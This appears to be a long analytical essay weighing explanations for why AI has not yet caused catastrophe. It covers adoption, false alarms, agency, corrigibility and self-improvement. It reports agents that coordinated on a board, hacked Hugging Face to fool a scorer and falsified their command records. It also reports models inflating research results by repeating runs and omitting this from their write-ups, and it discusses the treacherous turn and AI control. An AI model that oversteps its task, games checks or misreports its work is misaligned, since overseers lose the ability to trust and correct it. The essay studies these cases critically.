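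The group accepts control as a way to buy time while AI is close to human level. It doubts that control would work against much more capable AI, just as good passwords stop ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. It also expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think outside bottlenecks would still apply, but concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does begin improving itself.

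### What the adoption figures can settle

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that making a tool available is different from people using it for serious work. Surveys in which most doctors say they use AI include doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. In one such survey, only about 12% of doctors used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023.

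American figures from 2026 mostly support what they say about the average firm. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 17 to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20 to 23% expected to use it within six months. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

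Workers have adopted AI faster than firms. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows the share who use generative AI at work rising from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025. But much of this use is shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (2026) measures the share of people doing each job task who use AI for it. That share is at least 20% for more than 40% of tasks, but at least 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks.

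The AI Futures Project has a point about the leading adopters, though. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60% use AI, about three times the national share. Snider reports that by November 2026 people were leaving Claude unsupervised on a computer for weeks, which is a lot of access to grant within four years of ChatGPT's release.

Average adoption has little to do with catastrophe, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept for deliberate misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they write that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for optimism about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and on how well society can absorb attacks. They point out that free automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no unaided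 person could match, and that these became core tools of defence. They also admit that fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites for a time in the early internet, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

A misaligned AI would not have to wait for the average firm to adopt AI either. It would need access to a few important systems, and AI companies are likely to grant it before anyone else does. So slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but it does little to explain why no AI has taken control. For that, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on control without alignment, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard". This is the weakest part of their case, because their defences rely partly on other AI systems, which, as the AI Futures Project points out, are no help if they are misaligned too.

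Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events, because they thought most of the remaining error was due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that an AI system ranked above superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) on questions taken from prediction platforms. In reply, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) suggested that the top systems may be largely copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

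The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, AI was approaching the accuracy of the site's users' combined forecast but was still far behind its top professionals. The ForecastBench result is more recent, so AI may have caught up since. But the prediction was that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, so matching them would not refute it.

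Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Such persuasion matters more for control, since an AI that could persuade its operators to do anything would be hard to contain, but it is also harder to test. In one study they discuss, subjects could lose at most a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

### False alarms

Sceptics also argue that people have heard such warnings before. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose has described a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount the warnings because companies keep releasing AI systems and the world has not ended. The best example comes from AI itself. Comparisons with railways and electricity are weak, since Victorians worried about accidents and "railway madness", and hardly about human extinction.

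In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and released only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It was not worried that GPT-2 itself would take control of anything. OpenAI called the limited release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

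OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent Brown University graduates published a replica of the full model. When OpenAI released the full model itself that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The fear had some basis, however. Readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

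Anyone has been able to download GPT-2 since then, and no company can restrict what people do with it. Its record is therefore a fair test of its danger, which was not very great. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the harm, or at least how soon it would come. That should make people somewhat more sceptical when a developer predicts misuse of its next model. It is almost no evidence about AI takeover, which OpenAI had not predicted. It also doesn't show that the delay was foolish, since waiting nine months to release a new kind of system did fairly little harm. The warning probably did more harm than the delay, because later warnings sounded less convincing to people who remembered it.

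A 2023 proposal better fits the charge that warnings of catastrophe were false alarms. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, classed models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 calculations as a possible existential risk if seriously misaligned. It wanted developers to pause or withdraw any that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already published a model above the lower limit, Llama 2, and in 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10^25 calculations. Users can remove the safeguards from such models, so safeguards are a poor explanation for the lack of catastrophe since. The lower limit was almost certainly far too cautious, though The Future Society proposed it as a precaution and had not predicted disaster at that level.

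### The claim that the evidence is missing

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis finds no recorded instance, up to November 2025, of any step in the sequence from Good's intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment. El Louadi argues that sixty years without any of these should make us more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe, and that governments should turn to harms they can already observe, such as lost jobs, bias and the concentration of power in a few companies.

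The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are much weaker evidence against the danger than they seem. Good predicted that the explosion would start once a machine could design better machines than people can, and for nearly all of that time no machine came close, so at most the last few years are relevant.

Much of El Louadi's argument relies on two graphs. One shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. El Louadi calculated this line from the growth in computing power used for training, using a formula that assumes a smooth relationship between computing power and performance. Because the line shows predicted rather than measured performance, it would have looked the same even if AI systems had begun to find much better training methods.

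The other graph shows annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while yearly spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models already scored around 90% in 2024, so the gains had to shrink however fast the models were improving.

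El Louadi also states that catastrophic failure rates have fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", but cites no measurement. El Louadi finds the models' habit of flattering users reassuring because it shows deference rather than a cold pursuit of power. The habit could equally show that training has taught the models to seek approval at the expense of the truth, which is close to what pessimists fear.

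El Louadi is right that the theory came long before any evidence for it, and that nobody had observed runaway self-improvement or lethal misalignment by November 2025. But the distinction between observed and speculative risks can support only limited conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a milder version, calling catastrophic misalignment speculative because further research might show that the true risk is zero. Any disaster without a precedent counts as speculative until it happens or somebody rules it out. The AI Futures Project compares this to the attitude of many sensible people in early March 2020. They thought a severe global pandemic unlikely because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan, and governments that waited for proof lost weeks they could have used to prepare.

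## The view that agency and lasting goals were missing

Many people who expected AI to be dangerous had in mind a machine that pursues a lasting goal, which ChatGPT was not. The machine in the Riemann parable works towards its aim for as long as it takes and treats anyone who interferes as an obstacle, whereas a chatbot answers the question and stops. If the warnings were about machines that act in pursuit of goals, several years of mostly harmless chatbots are little evidence against them.

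People who say chatbots lacked agency or goals can mean at least three things. A system may lack skill at long tasks, so that it loses track after twenty steps or cannot recover from a mistake. It may lack lasting goals, so that whatever it pursues in one conversation is gone in the next. Or it may lack any motive to oppose people. A system can have some of these traits without the others. A builder who spends a year on somebody's house has the skill, and a goal that lasts as long as the contract, but no wish to fight the owner. AI companies would like their agents to be similar. A takeover would seem to require skill, lasting goals and a hostile motive, although a user can supply the motive by typing it in.

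### Tools, simulators and agents

Well before ChatGPT, researchers were arguing about whether advanced AI has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that it does not. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each of which would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a chip, and deliver the result. Together, the services could eventually do everything a superintelligence could, without any one system having plans for the world. People would combine the services and decide what to use them for.

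The essayist Gwern Branwen had already explained, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), why this arrangement might not last. Gwern argued that agents have a commercial advantage, since a program that recommends a trade has to wait for somebody to approve it and loses money to a program that places the trade itself. Gwern also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because one that can choose its data, its experiments and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever people give it. If this is right, companies will keep turning tools into agents as long as agents do the job better.

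Language models were not clearly tools or agents. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus described a model trained to predict text as a simulator. Such a model can continue a story in the voice of a scheming villain, who is in some sense an agent, without sharing the villain's aims, and can then write as a kindly librarian. This description fits early chatbots fairly well, since the love that Bing's chatbot professed for the New York Times reporter did not outlast the conversation. It fits later systems less well because companies trained them with rewards for completing tasks, which favors models that do not give up easily.

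In his 2023 essay *The Agency Overhang*, Jeffrey Ladish warned about the gap between what models knew and what they could carry out. He argued that an AI might become superhuman in many respects while still being bad at planning. Once somebody closed this "agency gap", the system could quickly go from relatively harmless to extremely dangerous, because it could use everything it knew to acquire money and computers, manipulate large groups of people and improve itself. Ladish did not oppose all work on agents, but wanted researchers to begin with weaker models and strict security.

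### The exchange about corrigibility

The fullest argument about this view took place in the replies to a comment that Barnett posted, apparently in early 2024. His earlier post on GPT-4's moral judgement had dealt with what models know. He now argued that chatbots also act on what they understand, carrying out instructions as people intend them. He said they can explain what an off-switch is and what would happen if somebody used it, yet they let people shut them down, and they don't pursue long-term goals unless someone trains them to. Barnett did not think this made alignment easy at every level of intelligence, but he thought it should make people significantly more hopeful and was frustrated that it often hadn't.

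The critic who answered him at greatest length was apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*. (*Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of his forecasts, also uses the critic's term "agency skills".) The critic replied that he and others had always expected weak AI to follow instructions, and quoted a long passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to show it. In Bostrom's story, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. The machines then get smarter, the accidents become rarer, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. A research group tests a much more general system in a closed environment, finds it cooperative, and goes ahead. Then comes what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI that behaved well while weak turns against people once it is strong enough.

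Barnett answered that this would be a good reply if chatbots were only pretending to be helpful, which he did not believe. The critic did not believe it either, but pointed out that Bostrom had also described a treacherous turn that does not begin with pretence. An AI that wants to make its sponsor happy will be helpful until it is intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The critic thought it plausible, though far from certain, that GPT-4 similarly had values that were nearly right, but not close enough to survive a huge increase in intelligence. Barnett agreed that this was plausible.

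The critic's main argument was that chatbots had little agency. They knew a great deal but were "only a tiny bit agentic", since nobody had trained them to pursue long-term goals and they were very bad at it when people tried to make them do so. He therefore said they were not the systems that he, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned about. In an older account of how general AI might arrive, a machine would first learn to act, perhaps by playing increasingly hard video games, and would learn about the world afterwards. Such a machine might already be plotting by the time it first seemed friendly.

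The critic thought it was good news that language models learned about the world first, because this gave researchers time to study models' internals, read their written reasoning and use weaker AIs to monitor stronger ones. He still put the chance of disaster above 50%, largely because he now thought there was less time left and had become more pessimistic about people coordinating.

Barnett saw a problem of definition, because if developers build a useful AI that lets people shut it down, one can always say "those aren't the type of AIs we were worried about". And if such AIs can compete with the dangerous kind, nobody needs to build it. The critic replied that nobody knew how to "just create" them. Developers instilled corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, by prompting and imperfect training. The critic thought these methods would probably fail on much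 more agentic systems, though he was quite uncertain.

Barnett's objection is strong against anyone who never says what a dangerous AI would look like, but weaker against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who wrote about AIs with long-term goals years before there were well-behaved chatbots to explain away. The critic was also fairly precise about what he thought was missing. He tentatively thought that the only major gap left between the chatbots of the time and dangerous AI was agency skills, meaning the ability to work autonomously towards ambitious goals, in diverse and challenging environments, over long periods. That would make it hard for him to dismiss a later system that had these skills and behaved well.

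The two then predicted what would happen as AI acquired agency and lasting goals. The critic feared that corrigibility problems would stay mild while AIs were worse agents than people and become severe just as the AIs caught up, so that everyone would discover the problem too late or almost too late. Barnett expected agency to increase gradually over about four years, with no clear point at which it passed the human level. He expected corrigibility to stay roughly constant, at least for models trained with ten to a thousand times more computing power.

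When Barnett asked how sharp the change would be, the critic had no ready answer. He conceded that the longer human-level agency took to arrive, the more likely it was that a period of half-capable agents would come first, and he did not know how corrigible those agents would be. He suggested they find something to bet on, but Barnett preferred to just wait for the world not to end.

### From Auto-GPT to agents that work for weeks

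Most of the agents people had seen by then resembled Auto-GPT, a free program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. The user typed in a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 to break the goal into steps, let the model search the web and write files, and fed the results back to it for the next step. In principle the program could continue indefinitely, but it tended to repeat itself, lose information it had found and run up a bill.

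Within weeks of Auto-GPT's release in 2023, a user set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, settled on the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded, and posted about it on Twitter. This tested what AI systems were missing in 2023 better than much of the theory did. The program had a hostile goal from its user and access to the internet, but it lacked the skill to carry out that goal.

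AI systems acquired much of that skill over the next three years. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has measured the length of coding tasks that AI can reliably complete, and the summary of Kokotajlo's forecasts gives its doubling time as six months. At that rate, the length would have grown about ninetyfold between Auto-GPT's release and July 2026, enough to turn a five-minute task into a full working day. Snider reported that by November 2026 people trusted Claude alone with a computer for weeks. The half-capable agents that the critic had wondered about now existed, and people could observe their behaviour.

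### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had accidentally been given impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, agents noticed traces of one another on a shared system, and one started a message board.

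Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

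The agents had little reason to attack anybody. According to OpenAI's first account, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they broke in to steal solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the board, the agents already had a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. The agents thought this was not enough, because they expected an automated scorer to check how each of them had got its answer and to fail any that had cheated.

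So the agents set out to trick the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, although the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents feared, so they could have submitted their stolen answers on the first evening and passed.

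This was poor judgement, but the work that followed was skilled. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of them. The agents invented mailboxes, rules for vetoing one another's plans and a system of signatures to stop impersonation. However, the first mailbox never received a message, and the agents duplicated work, got into conflicts and confidently announced theories that other agents soon disproved. They had not found a general way past the imagined check by the end of the period studied.

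The board also shows how goals can outlast the systems that hold them. Each agent had its own task and a limited budget, and stopped when the budget ran out. The agent that founded the board handed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, which then organised much of the cheating. Others gave up their own chances so that the rest could learn something. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run early for an experiment, but agreed when the others pressed it. Hundreds of agents shared a goal that continued as old ones stopped and new ones joined, so no agent had to care about anything for longer than its own run.

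Barnett had found it reassuring that chatbots do not try to preserve themselves. These agents mostly didn't either, but their willingness to stop did not help OpenAI. Bostrom had anticipated something like this in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that an AI may not care whether it survives if it expects others to keep pursuing its goals.

Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the access it had. A third asked permission to email a researcher from a hacked account, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. These three were exceptions, and a more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible,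 peers doing it. We should continue." Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) highlights that only a handful of agents considered telling OpenAI, and none did.

The agents also sometimes falsified the record. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the cases the investigators noticed were small tests, though more careful deception would have been harder to spot. The agents were again trying to fool the scorer. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That is somewhat reassuring, but people read the same transcripts, and a technique that fools a program reading them can also fool a person.

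The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) gives later figures of about 17,600 recovered actions and five customer datasets, along with a database and some collections of source code. Hugging Face found no altered software that had reached users, but as Dubach points out, this does not show that the agents were unable to alter any.

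This was far from a catastrophe by the definition used here, since nobody died, Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and most of them had already stopped. But OpenAI had told the agents to work alone on separate exercises, and they instead organised themselves, attacked a company unconnected to the exercises, and kept going after recognising that they shouldn't. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a warning shot and reported researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

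The six-day inquiry covered only part of what happened. OpenAI chose the period, agreed the questions in advance, and could remove confidential details. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and broke into more of the company's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators examined neither. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader objected strongly to these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash. Someone also asked for the name of the agent that refused, so that people could honour it.

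### The agents that caused no trouble

Most agents don't behave this way. Even in the July tests, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched used the board. This probably reflects a lack of opportunity more than restraint, given how many of those on the board joined the attack. But it suggests that agents tend to misbehave in particular conditions. These agents often had an impossible task, and they had just found hundreds of others already cheating. They were also doing a hacking exercise, so breaking into one more computer may have seemed a smaller step than it would to an agent doing accounting work.

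The weeks that Claude spends working alone, and the good behaviour that Snider describes on the Riemann project, are evidence from more ordinary conditions. But the Riemann proof had to pass a check that tampering with transcripts would not help with, and the project became famous because it succeeded. Few people outside the company would have heard about an agent that spent three weeks producing nothing, or one that took a shortcut nobody noticed.

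The events of July were not isolated. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Nobody can calculate how often such incidents happen without knowing how many millions of tasks agents completed over the same period.

### How the predictions turned out

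Barnett was right that agency would increase gradually. More than three years passed between Auto-GPT and the agents of July 2026, and nobody can point to the month in which AI became a real agent. This counts against Ladish's fear of a sudden jump, but only mildly, because Ladish had called the jump a risk, not a certainty.

Whether corrigibility stayed roughly constant depends on how strictly one defines it. The investigators' account doesn't show any agent resisting shutdown. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents noted this and waited for access to return. But people can correct an AI only if they know what it has been doing, and the agents tampered with the records and told nobody. Nobody had reason to worry that GPT-4 would do that on such a scale.

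Barnett could reply that the models became more skilled but their disposition did not change. This reply has some support, since OpenAI's o1 had already found a way round its test environment in 2024. The agents of 2026 did something similar, this time to another company, working over several days in a group of hundreds. But if the tendency to get round obstacles has been constant, constant corrigibility is much less reassuring than it sounded in 2024, because the same disposition does more damage as skill grows.

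The critic was right that serious trouble would come with agency, but so far he seems to have been wrong about the timing. He feared that the problem would stay mild until AIs were about as good at being agents as people are. In July it was already severe enough to make headlines, while the agents were still badly misreading their own situation. Four months later, the models that Epoch AI tested still fell short of its standard for employees. This is encouraging because people have had a warning while they could still easily switch the agents off. Barnett's four years run until roughly early 2028, and either man could still turn out to be right about agents that match or exceed people.

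Gwern's argument has held up better than Drexler's, since companies did turn their tools into agents. But the July events suggest that Drexler's kind of system is not automatically safe. Each agent was supposed to do one limited job and deliver the result, much like one of Drexler's services, but together they behaved like a system with larger plans. Drexler had thought developers could easily prevent such collusion, partly by using different systems. OpenAI had not tried that remedy, since most of the July agents were copies of a single model. Few companies are likely to pay for a thousand different models when copies of the best one are cheaper.

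### What the explanation must now predict

The view convincingly explains why there was no catastrophe in 2023. ChaosGPT was told to destroy humanity and could do almost nothing towards it. By December 2026, lack of skill no longer explains much of the absence of catastrophe, at least for computer work lasting days or weeks. Agents still make bad decisions, but they can organise a long project, recover from setbacks and recruit help.

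Lasting goals have arrived only in part. The July agents kept a project going for days by passing it from one to another, but the evidence comes from a single test, and nobody has shown that an agent kept the aim of fooling scorers in its next job. OpenAI calls the model that did most of the work "highly persistent", so developers can train for part of this. They also have a commercial reason to do so, because a customer who hires an agent to run a business for a year will want it to remember its goals from months earlier.

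A separate motive to oppose people still seems to be rare, which supporters of this view might cite, but an agent with an ordinary goal and enough skill may come to oppose people simply because they are in the way. The July agents did not need a separate motive. They were trying to get a passing score, found that they could not get it honestly, and targeted another company's computers because something useful might be there. In this respect they were closer than any chatbot to the machine in the Riemann parable, except that they understood that nobody had asked for this.

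If the view is right, incidents like the one in July should become more serious as agents work for longer, and the worst should come from agents whose goals carry over from one job to the next. Developers should also find these agents harder to correct. The critic's fear will have been wrong if, by 2028, companies have agents that remember their aims for a year, manage other agents and plan about as well as a competent person, and these agents still report their failures and stop when told to. In that case, he could not defend it just by naming another missing ingredient.

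## The view that AI programming has not yet become runaway self-improvement

People who worried about AI singled out programming because AI systems are software. Unlike a machine that learns to translate, one that learns to program can work on improving its own ability to learn. An agent that can work alone for weeks can spend that time building its successor. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* states the assumption behind this worry, which is that AI research consists largely of speeding up complicated software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering.

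Claude now writes nearly all the code at Anthropic, and people are still in charge there. One explanation is that self-improvement takes more than programming, so it has either not started or not yet sped up much.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking. His argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), runs like this:

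1. People build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Its successors do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind.
4. People never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

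Good did not claim that humans must lose control, since the condition in step 4 leaves that open. He also did not give programming any special role. His argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.

Yudkowsky's "seed AI", an idea from around 2000, starts from much less. A seed AI is a program built to understand and rewrite its own design. The argument goes:

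1. People write a program that understands its own design well enough to improve it.
2. The improved program is better at many things, including improving itself.
3. It therefore finds changes that the earlier version would have missed, and finds them at the speed of a computer.
4. If each round gains enough to make the next one possible, the program soon goes from below human level to far above it.
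5. People cannot correct a mind that far ahead of them, so they lose control unless its goals were right from the beginning.

A seed AI could be hopeless at law or poetry, but it has to work out which changes would make a mind smarter and check that they did. That amounts to the whole of AI research, and writing code that someone else has asked for is only part of it. The popular version of both arguments, in which a machine that programs as well as its makers soon escapes them, leaves out the work of finding and testing improvements.

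### A simple model

Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treated step 4 as an economic problem about the returns on reinvesting intelligence to make more of it. A much cruder model is enough to show what the dispute is about. In this model, each doubling of an AI's ability multiplies the speed of AI research by *s*, because better AI does the research faster. Each doubling also multiplies the work needed for the next one by *h*, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Each doubling therefore takes *h*/*s* times as long as the one before.

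Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| Doubling | Accelerating (*s* = 2, *h* = 1.5) | Fading (*s* = 1.5, *h* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 16 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 21.3 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 28.4 months |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 37.9 months |
| All five | about 3 years | nearly 10 years |

When *s* is larger, ability rises 32-fold in about three years, and all later doublings would fit into the following year. The doubling cannot continue forever, so some limit, such as the supply of chips, would end the explosion, but perhaps only after AI had far surpassed any person. When *h* is larger, AI keeps improving without an explosion, even though it speeds up its own development throughout.

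The two cases are hard to tell apart early on because measures of AI ability are rough. After two years, the accelerating AI's ability has doubled about 2.4 times and the fading one's about 1.75 times.

The model leaves out the fact that companies buy more computing power every year, which can keep the doublings regular even when *h* is larger than *s*. It also treats *s* as fixed, but *s* depends on how much of the research AI can do. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few per cent, so a company could automate most of its research and speed it up rather little.

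### How much of the work AI now does

In Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers predicted that machines would take over engineering before coming up with ideas, and would start with coding. Before Anthropic released a coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that went into the company's products and systems. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In October, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* took that figure from a securities filing, which also put the code each engineer contributed per day at over 45 times the 2024 level.

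The amount of code written is a poor measure of progress, as Anthropic admits. When the amount was only eight times the old level, the company called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One guess, in a post from Redwood Research, is that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code of little value.

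Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring research work more directly, by tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. At the second-highest level of automation, Claude does most of the task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

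By this estimate Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the work fully autonomously. The rise is striking, but Claude did the rating, and a rating by someone else would be more convincing. Anthropic's other internal evidence also relies on self-assessment. In March 2026 the median guess among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence, partly because people judge their own speedup badly.

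METR then studied Anthropic's progress from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Globaia's summary of the findings adds METR's guess that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speedup by October 2026. The speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, since AI could not yet contribute in highly significant ways on its own to the most important parts of training.

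This is the best evidence that the process has begun. Greenblatt, who also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the measure covers well-specified tasks, which AI companies find easiest to train for. The public also has to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

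### The parts of research that AI still does badly

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each devise a new method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The target was SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

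GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. The model seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's did so only in passing. A company that used such a model as a researcher would need people to check everything it reported, which would use up some of the time saved. This misreporting is also a reason for caution about the 26% figure, which relies on one Claude model's account of the work and another's rating of it.

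Newer models had probably come across SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding it from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after some bad results. So the models had trouble making a known good idea work, as well as coming up with ideas.

However, the test is hard. Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded, and most human researchers would probably fail to match a particular success on demand. The test also covered only one method, which is a very small sample.

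Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further money for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

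The agents understood the questions and started in much the same directions as the human authors. Then they tested their ideas on tiny or made-up datasets, treated the failures as findings, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

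The reviewers may have been harsh because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that a machine had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, are also known for expecting slow progress. But scores of one and two would still be low after allowing for a lot of bias, and the team released its reviews so that others can check them.

The same generation of models does far better when given a fixed score to improve. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. AI has also begun to contribute new ideas in public contests to train a small model as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification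 gaming* reports that Fable 5 introduced real innovations in one such contest, where slightly older models had mostly adjusted settings.

METR's latest tests showed the same unevenness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful.

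By late 2026, AI could program about as well as the people who build it, but it had not begun runaway self-improvement. This is strong evidence against the popular version of the argument. It does not count against Good's or Yudkowsky's version, because no machine yet has all of the skill that either of them required.

### Lasting bottlenecks or a slow start

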